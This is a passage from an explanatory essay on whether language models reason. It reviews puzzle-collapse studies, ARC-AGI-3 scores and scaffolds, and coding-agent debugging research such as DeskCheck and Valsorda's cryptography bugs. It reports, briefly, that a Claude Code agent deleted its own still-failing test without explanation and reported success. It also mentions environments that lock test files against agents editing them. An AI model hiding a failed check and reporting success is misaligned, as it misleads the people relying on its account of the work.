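- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacked blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that did not reason at length, and also tested o3-mini. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had room for more text. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse.

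The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took this as support for his view that neural networks generalise well only near their training data. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025), he pointed out that a classical AI program solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957. He admitted that many people make mistakes with eight discs, but argued that computers are supposed to be better than people at such things.

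Alex Lawsen published the quickest reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. The models could not have printed that many moves within their output limits, and some wrote that they were stopping for that reason. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves instead, models wrote correct ones. He also noticed that the river crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple had counted these cases as failures.

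Lawsen later said he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors. Its point about unsolvable crossings is correct, but output limits explain only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. If a move takes about 10 tokens, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, found that models already had trouble at around eight discs, which take 255 moves. It also found that models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the unsolvable cases.

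Small mistakes that add up, as in Douglas and Bricken's argument, would produce the same collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, gets all 255 moves right only 8% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this build-up of mistakes in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave a small model the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, asked it for one move at a time, and used repeated votes to catch mistakes. The system moved 20 discs in more than a million steps without an error.

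That result shows that a model can complete a long sequence of moves if a scaffold divides the work and corrects errors. It is weak evidence about reasoning on an unfamiliar problem, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. More usefully for that question, Apple observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but broke a rule within the first few moves of a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference, since the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks.

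### Searching or wandering?

A wrong final answer doesn't reveal how a model looked for the right one. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, therefore examined the search itself. They call a search systematic if it meets three criteria:

- **Validity:** every step obeys the rules of the problem.
- **Effectiveness:** the search reaches at least one solution.
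- **Necessity:** every step helps to reach a solution or to rule out a dead end.

Six models, from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, attempted eight tasks with known procedures, such as factorising numbers and playing the Game of 24. The models were prompted to write each step in a fixed format so that a program could check it.

Some steps broke the rules, for example by using a number twice. In other cases, a model returned to the wrong point after a dead end, or kept using information that an earlier step had made out of date. Models also repeated themselves. One model, asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of space.

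Lu and colleagues use a simple model to show why this becomes serious on large problems. Suppose a search involves *d* two-way decisions and *m* of the possible endings are solutions. If *q* is the chance of not overlooking the right branch at a decision, the chance of finding at least one solution is:

1 − (1 − *q*ᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

With a 10% chance of overlooking a branch, *q* is 0.9:

| Decisions | One solution | Ten solutions |
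|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 6% |

In the column for ten solutions, a wandering model nearly always succeeds at five decisions and nearly always fails at fifty, though it searches the same way in both cases, so a short test can mislead. Lu and colleagues found a broadly similar decline when they asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All six models found a smaller share of the orderings as the total number grew, and the smaller models declined sooner.

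The formula applies to any searcher with a fixed chance of overlooking something, including a tired person without notes. The decline therefore can't show whether a model lacks a search method or has one and makes mistakes with it. The logs of repeated attempts are better evidence that it lacks one, because a searcher with a working list of rejected options would not keep trying the same sum.

All six models date from early 2025 or before, and they had to search in writing, without running code. A coding agent could normally list the orderings with a few lines of Python.

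### Does reflection correct a mistake?

An agent whose test has failed knows that something is wrong and may have an error message to work from. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) chose a task with weaker signals. They asked models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people override a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

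Eight models took part, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and three non-reasoning models. Each question had to have one right answer and a tempting wrong one, and could not be copied from an existing test. Three AI judges scored the results. The models then wrote an explanation of each failure and tried again.

The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%. But in 85% of the failed second attempts, the model repeated the same kind of mistake. In one case, o4-mini proposed a familiar puzzle about lily pads, said it was not part of the test, and then proposed it again after the judges had rejected it because it was. Asking only for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. Based on each model's average, reasoning and non-reasoning models both gained about 22 percentage points.

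The 85% is less serious than it seems because a few kinds of mistake accounted for most failures. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that about 75% of the second failures would have matched the first by chance. The excess of roughly 11 points is still unlikely to be an accident. Another weakness is that the judges agreed only moderately with human graders. The study also had no human comparison group and doesn't cover models released since.

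The finding most relevant to debugging is that the models could state a constraint and then violate it. Explicit hypotheses and written criticism help little if they don't affect what the model does next.

### Changing course without words

A model can also reconsider before it writes anything. Latent reasoning models repeat part of their internal computation several times before producing text. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. Researchers can stop Huginn after any repetition and see which answer it would give at that point.

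On 260 multiple-choice questions, Huginn first spread its probability over the options and then began to favour one. In 32% of cases, it settled on an answer for at least three steps and later changed to another. When asked how to classify starfish, it first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". In 72% of these changes, the option it dropped was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. That is far above the 25% that Cui and Ye give as the chance rate, and also far above one in three, which is a fairer comparison because their figures divide the dropped answers among three wrong options.

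Random trial and error would not produce this pattern. Something in the later steps corrects a superficial first guess, much as a person might reject "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball question. Still, only 52% of the changes ended on the correct answer. Accuracy was higher when the model backtracked, but Cui and Ye did not block backtracking to test whether accuracy fell, so they haven't shown that backtracking caused the higher accuracy. The model was also choosing among four given answers, whereas finding the cause of a bug usually requires coming up with the possible causes first.

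### ARC-AGI-3: a game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the most direct test so far, a set of 135 turn-based games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels combine what earlier levels introduced. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols.

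They also made sure that blind trial and error would fail. In one test, a program played at random for a million steps and was not supposed to complete any level after the introductory one. A more selective search won a preview competition in 2025. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, tried as many of those as possible, and scored 12.58% on an early set of games.

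The score depends on how few actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in the official scorer for a completed level, where *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline:

level score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

If the baseline is 10 actions, a player who takes 10 scores 100%, one who takes 20 scores 25%, and one who takes 100 would score 1%. Nobody can score above 115% on a level, which limits the effect of a lucky shortcut. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A player who finishes the first three at the human pace therefore scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If the player takes twice as many actions on each, the score is 10%.

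The official test stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. A model with a total below 1% must therefore have finished very little, rather than finishing everything slowly.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed on their first encounter. The baseline for a level was the median number of actions among the players who finished, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of players was even. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that some people solved each game, not that most people would solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

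Under these rules, the score counts actions in the game but not thinking, so a player who tries things to see what happens scores worse than one who works out the consequences first. In Dennett's terms, the first is a Skinnerian creature and the second a Popperian one. The score can't show whether the second player worked out the consequences by insight or by trying thousands of possibilities internally.

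### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%, when the foundation first published scores in March 2026. An April revision of the paper gave a less demanding baseline, and Claude Opus 4.6 then led with 0.50%.

The paper concluded, much as the critics argue, that reasoning models work where they have enough knowledge of a domain and an exact signal of correctness, while human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. Over the next six months, scores rose more than this conclusion suggests. According to Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

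Astra's other score, 99.9%, came from a different scaffold. The scaffold matters so much because it determines what the model keeps between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and the brief notes it had written, but not the reasoning that led to them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest part too.

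OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it when space ran out. With both changes, Sol no longer had to work out the game afresh on every turn. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for both arrangements on 55 private games. The "Provider Adapter" scaffold uses features that the model's developer built for general use to preserve reasoning and compact long histories.

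| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. Building on earlier work helped more than extra thinking before each move.

Deliberate reasoning, as defined earlier, includes remembering what the evidence has ruled out, and a model can't use a conclusion that its scaffold has deleted. Some of the failures in the spring and summer were therefore like Zeller's game of Mastermind played from memory, and are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seemed. A sceptic can answer that the standard scaffold did let models keep notes, and a careful reasoner would have written down what mattered. Astra's score of 62.7% partly measures how well it chose what to write down.

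ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the standard test gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, while the adapter depends on features that differ between companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. On that scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

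The higher score is still evidence about reasoning because the adapter contains no advice about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet similarly accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark. Such scaffolds can raise scores without making a model better at new problems. With one scaffold researchers developed on three public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a different game but stayed at 0% on yet another.

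### How Astra played

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models generally needed about as many actions as a person once they understood a game's rules. It had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games.

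Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It wrote down positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented during play. In one game, a note listed which mechanisms to extend and shorten, and in what order. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs for a maze with guards and moving patrols, and another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Together, these behaviors cover several of the abilities that define deliberate general reasoning. But the human players had no such tools, so the coding test isn't a fair comparison with them.

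These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models succeed only by making many attempts and keeping what works. If Astra tried many possibilities, it tried most of them internally and needed little feedback from the game to choose among them. The argument that models are less efficient than people is stronger if we measure efficiency in money. The standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses.

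### Were the games really new?

The private games were new, but the type of game was public before developers finished the later models, so they could have trained on thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3's reasoning correctly used the colour code from those benchmarks, which the prompt had not mentioned.

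An independent test suggests that some of Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to that genre of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used. These results are for Opus 5, and Astra might do better or worse.

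Researchers also disagree about why earlier models failed. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, blames perception. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of a public game in several forms. Given the picture as a table of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions when given an image, and 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. People needed about 10.

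This would mean that part of the early gap between people and models came from how the board was presented to the models. The foundation had argued the opposite, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games from the same numbers when it had a suitable scaffold. Banwait also ran each version only once, on a single level. In a second experiment, on a harder level, his briefing also told the model what the objects did and how they affected each other, which is much of what a player is supposed to find out.

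Banwait also built an agent around a small open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. He reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden games of the official competition, where entries must run on one graphics processor without internet access. The winner of the competition's first stage had scored 1.21. Banwait's program computes facts about the layout and guesses what each object does. It labels these guesses as guesses and pairs each with a quick action that would test it. On games he had not used in development, the first guesses were right between 6% and 50% of the time, so the agent had to test them. Banwait's result shows how much a weaker model can gain when an engineer supplies part of the method for forming and testing hypotheses.

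Even a perfect score would leave much of debugging untested. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. They also respond immediately, and the player can restart a level. An agent has much less to reason from when a program fails once in 200 runs, or only when thousands of people are using it.

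## How do coding agents find and fix bugs?

The log of an agent's run can show whether it worked out the cause of a bug or kept editing until the tests passed. It records what the agent wrote to itself, which commands it ran and what it changed.

### How often do agents think through the code?

*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,955 such logs. The agents were trying to resolve real issues from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Lite and the harder SWE-bench Pro, in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript projects. They used six scaffolds, with models from the Claude, GPT and MiniMax families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

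Liu and colleagues looked for "code reasoning", in which an agent works out what a piece of code would do when it runs, before taking its next action. For example, an agent might write that a loop never starts if the list is empty, so the function returns nothing. This is close to deriving what a hypothesis predicts, which is one item in the definition of deliberate general reasoning. It doesn't show whether the agent chose a good test or remembered what earlier tests had ruled out.

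A model, Claude Fable 5, sorted the logs by whether they contained code reasoning, and three people then checked a random sample of 120. Their majority verdict matched the model's label on 59 of the 60 logs labeled as containing code reasoning and on 53 of the 60 labeled as not containing it, so the method misses some code reasoning. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning, so those models may reason about code more often than their logs show.

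Code reasoning appeared in 66.95% of the runs. Agents resolved 69.84% of the issues in those runs and 50.81% in the others.

This is a correlation, and a gap of that size could appear even if code reasoning had no effect on success. Suppose that a strong model reasons about code in 90% of its runs and solves 75% of its tasks, that a weak model reasons in 40% and solves 45%, and that each model's success rate is the same with or without reasoning. If each model makes 1,000 runs, those with code reasoning succeed 66% of the time and the rest 49%, because a larger share of the first group came from the strong model.

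Differences between scaffolds could have a similar effect, so Liu and colleagues also tested the association within each of four scaffolds. The evidence was very strong for mini-SWE-Agent, a simple and widely used scaffold, but much weaker for the other three, with p-values between 0.021 and 0.048. A p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least that strong if none exists, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

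Task difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. Agents reasoned about code in 63.9% of runs on easy tasks and 70.5% on difficult ones. Since agents fail difficult tasks more often, this difference would make code reasoning look less useful than it is.

### Seven functions out of eight

An agent can run sensible tests and still miss part of a bug, as Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5 did with a bug in the web browser qutebrowser. When qutebrowser loads its settings, the function `migrate` calls eight helper functions in turn. The helpers expect a dictionary, a table of names and values. If the settings file contains a number or a true/false value instead, the program crashes. The bug report didn't list the affected functions, but it mentioned "iterating over settings values".

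The agent followed that hint too closely. It found the right part of the program and wrote tests for the seven helpers that loop over the values. The eighth, `_remove_empty_patterns`, has no such loop, but it checks whether a name is in the dictionary and deletes entries from it, and Python can't do either with a number. The agent's patch didn't fix this crash.

The agent's own tests couldn't reveal the eighth function, so more attempts at the other seven would not have helped. Following `migrate` through each of its calls with a bad value would have revealed it. When Liu and colleagues gave the same model a scaffold that made it trace the execution, it found the missing function and fixed the bug.

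Three other problems recurred in the logs. An agent running MiniMax-M3 wrote a nearly correct patch, spent 14 steps failing to set up a test for it, and submitted it untested. The patch failed three of the five hidden tests because of one wrong condition. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna overlooked requirements in a long issue description and edited only 15 of the 23 places the developers had changed. Another agent wrote a function to recognise items that aren't books and tested it on "DVD" and "Audiobook", but never on "dvd", which the function got wrong.

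### Making agents trace the code

To find out whether code reasoning helps, researchers have to change how much of it an agent does. Liu and colleagues built a scaffold for this called DeskCheck, after the old practice of checking a program at a desk by following it with pencil and paper. It works in five stages:

1. The agent reads the relevant files without changing anything.
2. It locates the bug. The scaffold maps which functions call which and selects a few paths through the program. The model makes up an input for each path and follows the execution step by step until something goes wrong. It doesn't write or run a test that reproduces the failure.
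3. It writes a patch, predicts what the patched code should do with several inputs, traces the patch on each, and revises it if the result is different.
4. It lists the requirements in the issue, starting with a clean context, and traces the patch against each one.
5. It works out unusual inputs and their correct outputs, turns them into tests, and runs these along with any suitable tests the project already has.

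Liu and colleagues compared DeskCheck with ordinary scaffolds on the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. They removed the projects' version history and cut off network access so agents could not look up the real fixes.

| Model | Solved with ordinary scaffold | Solved with DeskCheck | Gain in percentage points | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 54.72% | 65.25% | 10.53 | $0.41, rising to $0.52 |
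| GPT-5.6-Luna | 53.08% | 59.37% | 6.29 | $0.08, rising to $0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.82% | 51.16% | 8.34 | $1.31, rising to $1.59 |

These gains are in percentage points, although the paper writes them as percentages. Relative to the original success rates, they are increases of 12% to 19%. The measured success rates may be too low for both kinds of scaffold, because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct patches.

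DeskCheck cost 21% to 27% more per task than the ordinary agents, enough to pay for only about a quarter of another attempt. Across the three models, it solved 220 tasks that the ordinary agents had failed. Liu and colleagues then gave the ordinary agents two more attempts at each of these tasks. The agents solved only 37, so for most of the tasks, more attempts were not a substitute for tracing the code.

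The comparison slightly favours DeskCheck. Some of its 220 successes may have been lucky, and it was not rerun on the 36 tasks that only the ordinary agents solved. But luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 220 to 36.

#### Finding the defect without running tests

Liu and colleagues also measured how well agents located defects in 107 Python bugs. Before running any test, DeskCheck identified an average of 66% of the functions that the developers changed in their fixes. Claude Code identified 38%, although it ran an average of 8.5 reproduction tests per task. The final patches from mini-SWE-Agent changed 46% of these functions.

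Claude Code nearly caught up later, when its finished patches covered 58% of the right functions, compared with 60% for DeskCheck with the same model. But DeskCheck solved 59% of the bugs, while Claude Code solved 47%. A patch can change the right function and still be wrong, so some of DeskCheck's advantage must come from the later stages.

#### Which stages help?

To separate the stages, Liu and colleagues ran versions of DeskCheck with some of the tracing switched off. They used MiniMax-M3 on 100 tasks.

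| Stages with code reasoning | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| Locating the bug | 56 |
| Locating and repairing | 58 |
| Locating, repairing and checking requirements | 61 |
| All four | 68 |

Mini-SWE-Agent also solved 53, so dividing the work into stages didn't help by itself. Each of the next three rows adds only two or three tasks, which could be due to chance. The largest gain came from the final stage, where the agent reasons about what to test and then runs the tests, so reasoning helped most when the agent used it to improve its trials rather than replace them.

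DeskCheck helped most, though in a different way, with the patch that MiniMax-M3 had submitted untested. With DeskCheck, the model at first wrote the same faulty patch. It then imagined calling the new function from the program's main process, where the function was supposed to raise an error, and realized that it wouldn't. The ordinary agent had failed to set up a real test of this.

Tracing by hand also produces mistakes. When checking patches against the requirements, the agents reported violations on 804 tasks across the three models, then dismissed the reports on 262 of them as false alarms. The agents succeeded on 126 of those 262 tasks, so many of the dismissed reports were probably false.

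#### A missing ability or an unused one?

DeskCheck tells the model when to trace the code, without changing its weights or giving hints about particular bugs. The models do the tracing themselves, so they already had a useful ability that they often failed to use. This fits Herd's view that models are weak at controlling their own thinking, and it counts against the claim that they can't reason about unfamiliar code at all.

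A sceptic can fairly reply that knowing when to reason is part of reasoning, and that engineers supplied this part. But they supplied it once, as a general procedure for every task, which is much less help than diagnosing each bug for the agent.

The DeskCheck experiment used inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku, from Anthropic's smallest line. A stronger model might trace code without being told to and gain less from the scaffold. But strength alone may not be enough. In the logs, Claude Opus 4.5, working in a scaffold called OpenHands, showed code reasoning in only 22% to 33% of its runs, depending on task difficulty.

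Tracing everything would also be wasteful for simple bugs, and Zeller doesn't recommend his full method for every mistake either. In *ASAD*, Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026) describe a system that estimates how hard a bug is before choosing how many agents to use. It used a single agent for 73% of syntax and logic errors and up to four specialised agents for harder bugs, such as those involving several processes running at once. They report that it improved the rate of successful fixes by 12% to 20% over prompting a model to think step by step.

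### What happens after a failed repair?

In the simplest form of AI debugging, called self-repair, a model sees its failed program and the error message and writes a new version. Although this resembles learning from a mistake, each repair uses up an attempt that could have gone to a fresh solution. If a fresh attempt has a 20% chance of success and a repair has a 10% chance, the model would do better to start over. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) raises doubts about the method.

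Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repeated repairs lose their value. They gave 18 models the short Python problems in HumanEval, with one initial attempt and five rounds of repair. They then fitted a curve to the effectiveness of each round:

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀*e*^(−*λt*)

Here *E*₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, *t* is the number of repair rounds, and *λ* measures how quickly the repairs become less effective. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 had a *λ* of about 0.77, so each round was 46% as effective as the one before, and by the third round 10% of the original effectiveness remained. Adnan and Kuhn report that most models lost 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

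Some of this decline would happen even if a model debugged equally well in every round, because the bugs left over are the harder ones. To test whether the failed attempts themselves also contributed to it, Adnan and Kuhn deleted the conversation partway through and gave the model only the original problem. The total number of attempts stayed at six.

They tried this with nine models, restarting each at two points. Results improved in 16 of the 18 cases and fell slightly in the other two. At the better restart point, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. The models did better without the record of their failed fixes, probably because it kept leading them back to the same approach. A person who had kept track of five failed fixes, by contrast, would normally know more than someone starting again.

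Adnan and Kuhn also argue that reasoning makes a model better at sustained debugging, but the comparison between two versions of Phi-4 doesn't show this. The version trained for reasoning gained 22 percentage points from repairs, while ordinary Phi-4 gained about 10. However, the reasoning version had failed far more problems at the start, partly because its answers were hard for the test program to read. Repairs fixed 54% of its initial failures, compared with 59% for ordinary Phi-4.

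#### Bugs that survived 15 rounds

Larger models got stuck too. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) describes a tournament between programs that run imaginary delivery companies. Each program bids for parcels in an auction and then plans routes for its vehicles, with a time limit for both. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 wrote 40 of the programs. Whenever one failed, the researchers gave the error to the model that wrote it and asked for a new version.

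The models made few syntax errors but many logic errors. Some programs left parcels undelivered or tried to overload a vehicle. Danassis reports that a model quite often failed to fix a bug after 5 to 15 rounds, for example when a program kept exceeding its time limit, but doesn't give a count. The only remedy the researchers found was to start again from scratch. This happened mostly with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and less with GPT-5.

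In a simpler version of the task, Claude made one of its programs worse while trying to fix it. The program had to use A*, a standard search method that is guaranteed to find an optimal plan only if it never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal. Claude's first version met this condition. When told only that the program's plans weren't optimal, Claude hadn't identified the actual error, and it replaced the correct estimate with one that could be too high.

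#### Would a debugger help?

An error message may not contain enough information to identify the cause of a bug. For example, "Time limit exceeded" doesn't show which part of a program is slow. Programmers often use a debugger, which pauses a running program so they can inspect its variables and continue one line at a time.

Microsoft researchers built *debug-gym*, an environment that gives agents the same tool (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025). Their example is a short script that calculates the median price in a table of passengers. The script crashes because the table has no column called "Price". The error message identifies the missing column but doesn't list the ones that exist. An agent with only the message would have to guess the right name, but an agent with the debugger can stop the program at that point and print the column names.

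In the debug-gym environment, looking for information is an action, like editing code. At each step, the agent can set a breakpoint (a line where the program will pause), print a value, run its own command inside the paused program, or rewrite some code. It gets a reward only if all the tests pass, and the environment can lock the test files so the agent can't cheat by editing them. A debugger gives the agent access to better evidence, but the agent still has to decide where to pause the program and what to look at. In early 2025, debug-gym's developers described automatic code repair as a capability that AI had not yet attained.

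#### Do newer models still get stuck?

The decay measurements are a poor guide to current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 93.9% of the HumanEval problems on its first attempt and the rest on its second, so there was no decline to measure. Testing whether later models lose effectiveness in the same way would require harder tasks.

The 2026 logs contain related failures, such as the 14 steps an agent spent trying to set up one test. But the two extra attempts at DeskCheck's 220 tasks showed that starting again did not generally fix those agents' failures. Newer models may also make better use of their history. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did much better at ARC-AGI-3 when their scaffolds preserved more of their earlier reasoning, whereas Adnan and Kuhn's models improved when theirs was removed. This comparison is only suggestive, because playing games and fixing bugs are different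 tasks.

### Three bugs in new cryptographic code

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in Danassis's tournament, found three bugs for Filippo Valsorda in October 2025. Valsorda, a cryptographer who works on the Go programming language, explains in *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography* that he had just written a new implementation of ML-DSA, a digital signature method meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. His program rejected every valid signature. He spent half an hour looking for the cause, gave up for the night, and let Claude Code try.

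The agent found the bug within minutes. To check a signature, the program calculates some large numbers and keeps only their leading part. Valsorda's code took the leading part twice. This is like taking the thousands digit of 4,730, which is 4, and then taking the thousands digit of 4, which is 0.

Valsorda published the log under the name FiloSottile (2025). The agent read the code, ran the failing test and named the cause before editing anything. It then wrote a separate test to compare the numbers used in signing with those used in checking. The numbers used in checking began with a long row of zeros, as its explanation predicted. The agent's first patch passed the official tests.

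The agent was less careful at the end. Its own comparison test still failed after the patch, because the two sets of numbers now agreed at the start but differed from the 46th byte on. The agent printed some details, deleted the test without explaining the difference, and reported success. The mistake may have been in the deleted test, since the official tests passed, but the agent didn't find out. Valsorda threw the patch away and wrote a cleaner one himself.

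He then restored an older version of the program with two bugs he had already fixed, to see whether Claude could find those too. The first made the signing function run forever, because it rejected every signature it produced and tried again. The second log from FiloSottile (2025) shows how the agent narrowed this down:

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four checks rejects the signatures? | Print a message at each check | Always the first, which rejects values that are too large |
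| Which part of the value is too large? | Print its two parts | One is 7,425,094 but should be no more than about 78 |
| Is a constant used in the multiplication wrong? | Recalculate it in a separate program | It is correct, so the agent looks elsewhere |
| Are the constants that represent 1 and −1 wrong? | Convert them back to ordinary numbers | The one for 1 gives 4,484,289 |

The agent also noticed that it had forgotten to convert the numbers in its own printout to their ordinary form. It changed the two constants only after this last test, and the endless loop stopped. This log shows nearly everything in the definition of deliberate general reasoning. For example, the agent stated an explicit hypothesis, ran a test that could refute it, and did not return to the hypothesis afterwards.

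The signatures were still wrong because of the second bug. Valsorda had asked the agent to get the tests to pass, but it stopped before they did and said in its summary that a mismatch remained. He started a new session in case the earlier conversation would hinder the agent more than help it. After a few false starts, the agent found that a value was 32 bits long when it should have been 32 bytes.

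Three bugs are a small sample, and Valsorda chose to write about them because the first result surprised him. He disclosed that Anthropic had given him a free subscription, though it had not asked him to write anything. ML-DSA has a public specification, so the model may have known what correct code should do.

All three bugs had fast, reliable tests, so by the trial-and-error argument we would expect success. We would also expect a series of attempted patches, but in both logs the agent diagnosed the bug first and then made one fix. Valsorda's agent could run the program and inspect its values, while the models in the tournament got only an error report. This may explain much of the difference between the two results for Claude Opus 4.1, although the programs and bugs also differed.

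### Do people guess too?

Valsorda had fixed the wrong constants himself before he gave the bug to Claude. It took him "maybe an hour or two" of printing a lot of values and what he calls guesswork. Claude used much the same method and was faster. Guessing is part of how an expert debugs, so guesses in an agent's log don't show that the agent can't reason.

People also fail to catch the kind of bug that defeated the models in Danassis's tournament. Twelve of the competing programs came from graduate students, who had two to three weeks to write them in 2020. One student's program crashed in about 15 of its 112 matches per tournament. Danassis notes that many of the students' crashes, such as those caused by exceeding the time limit, would have been easy to fix. Yet student programs took the top five places. The researchers had debugged the models' programs before the tournament but left the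 students' as they were, so the ranking doesn't show who was better at debugging.

A fair comparison would need many kinds of bug, because people and models don't always find the same ones difficult. Valsorda thought the 32-bit mistake was the easier of his two older bugs. He saw that only the first four bytes of the signature matched the expected signature, which pointed to a value too short. Claude took longer on that bug than on the wrong constants. Valsorda suspects that the long, random-looking signatures in the test output made the pattern harder for Claude to notice.

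## How far do good tests carry agents, and what happens when tests are weak?

Valsorda's three bugs were small and came with fast, reliable tests. Two projects from 2026 had similarly strong checks for correctness but were thousands of times larger.

### Translating Bun into Rust

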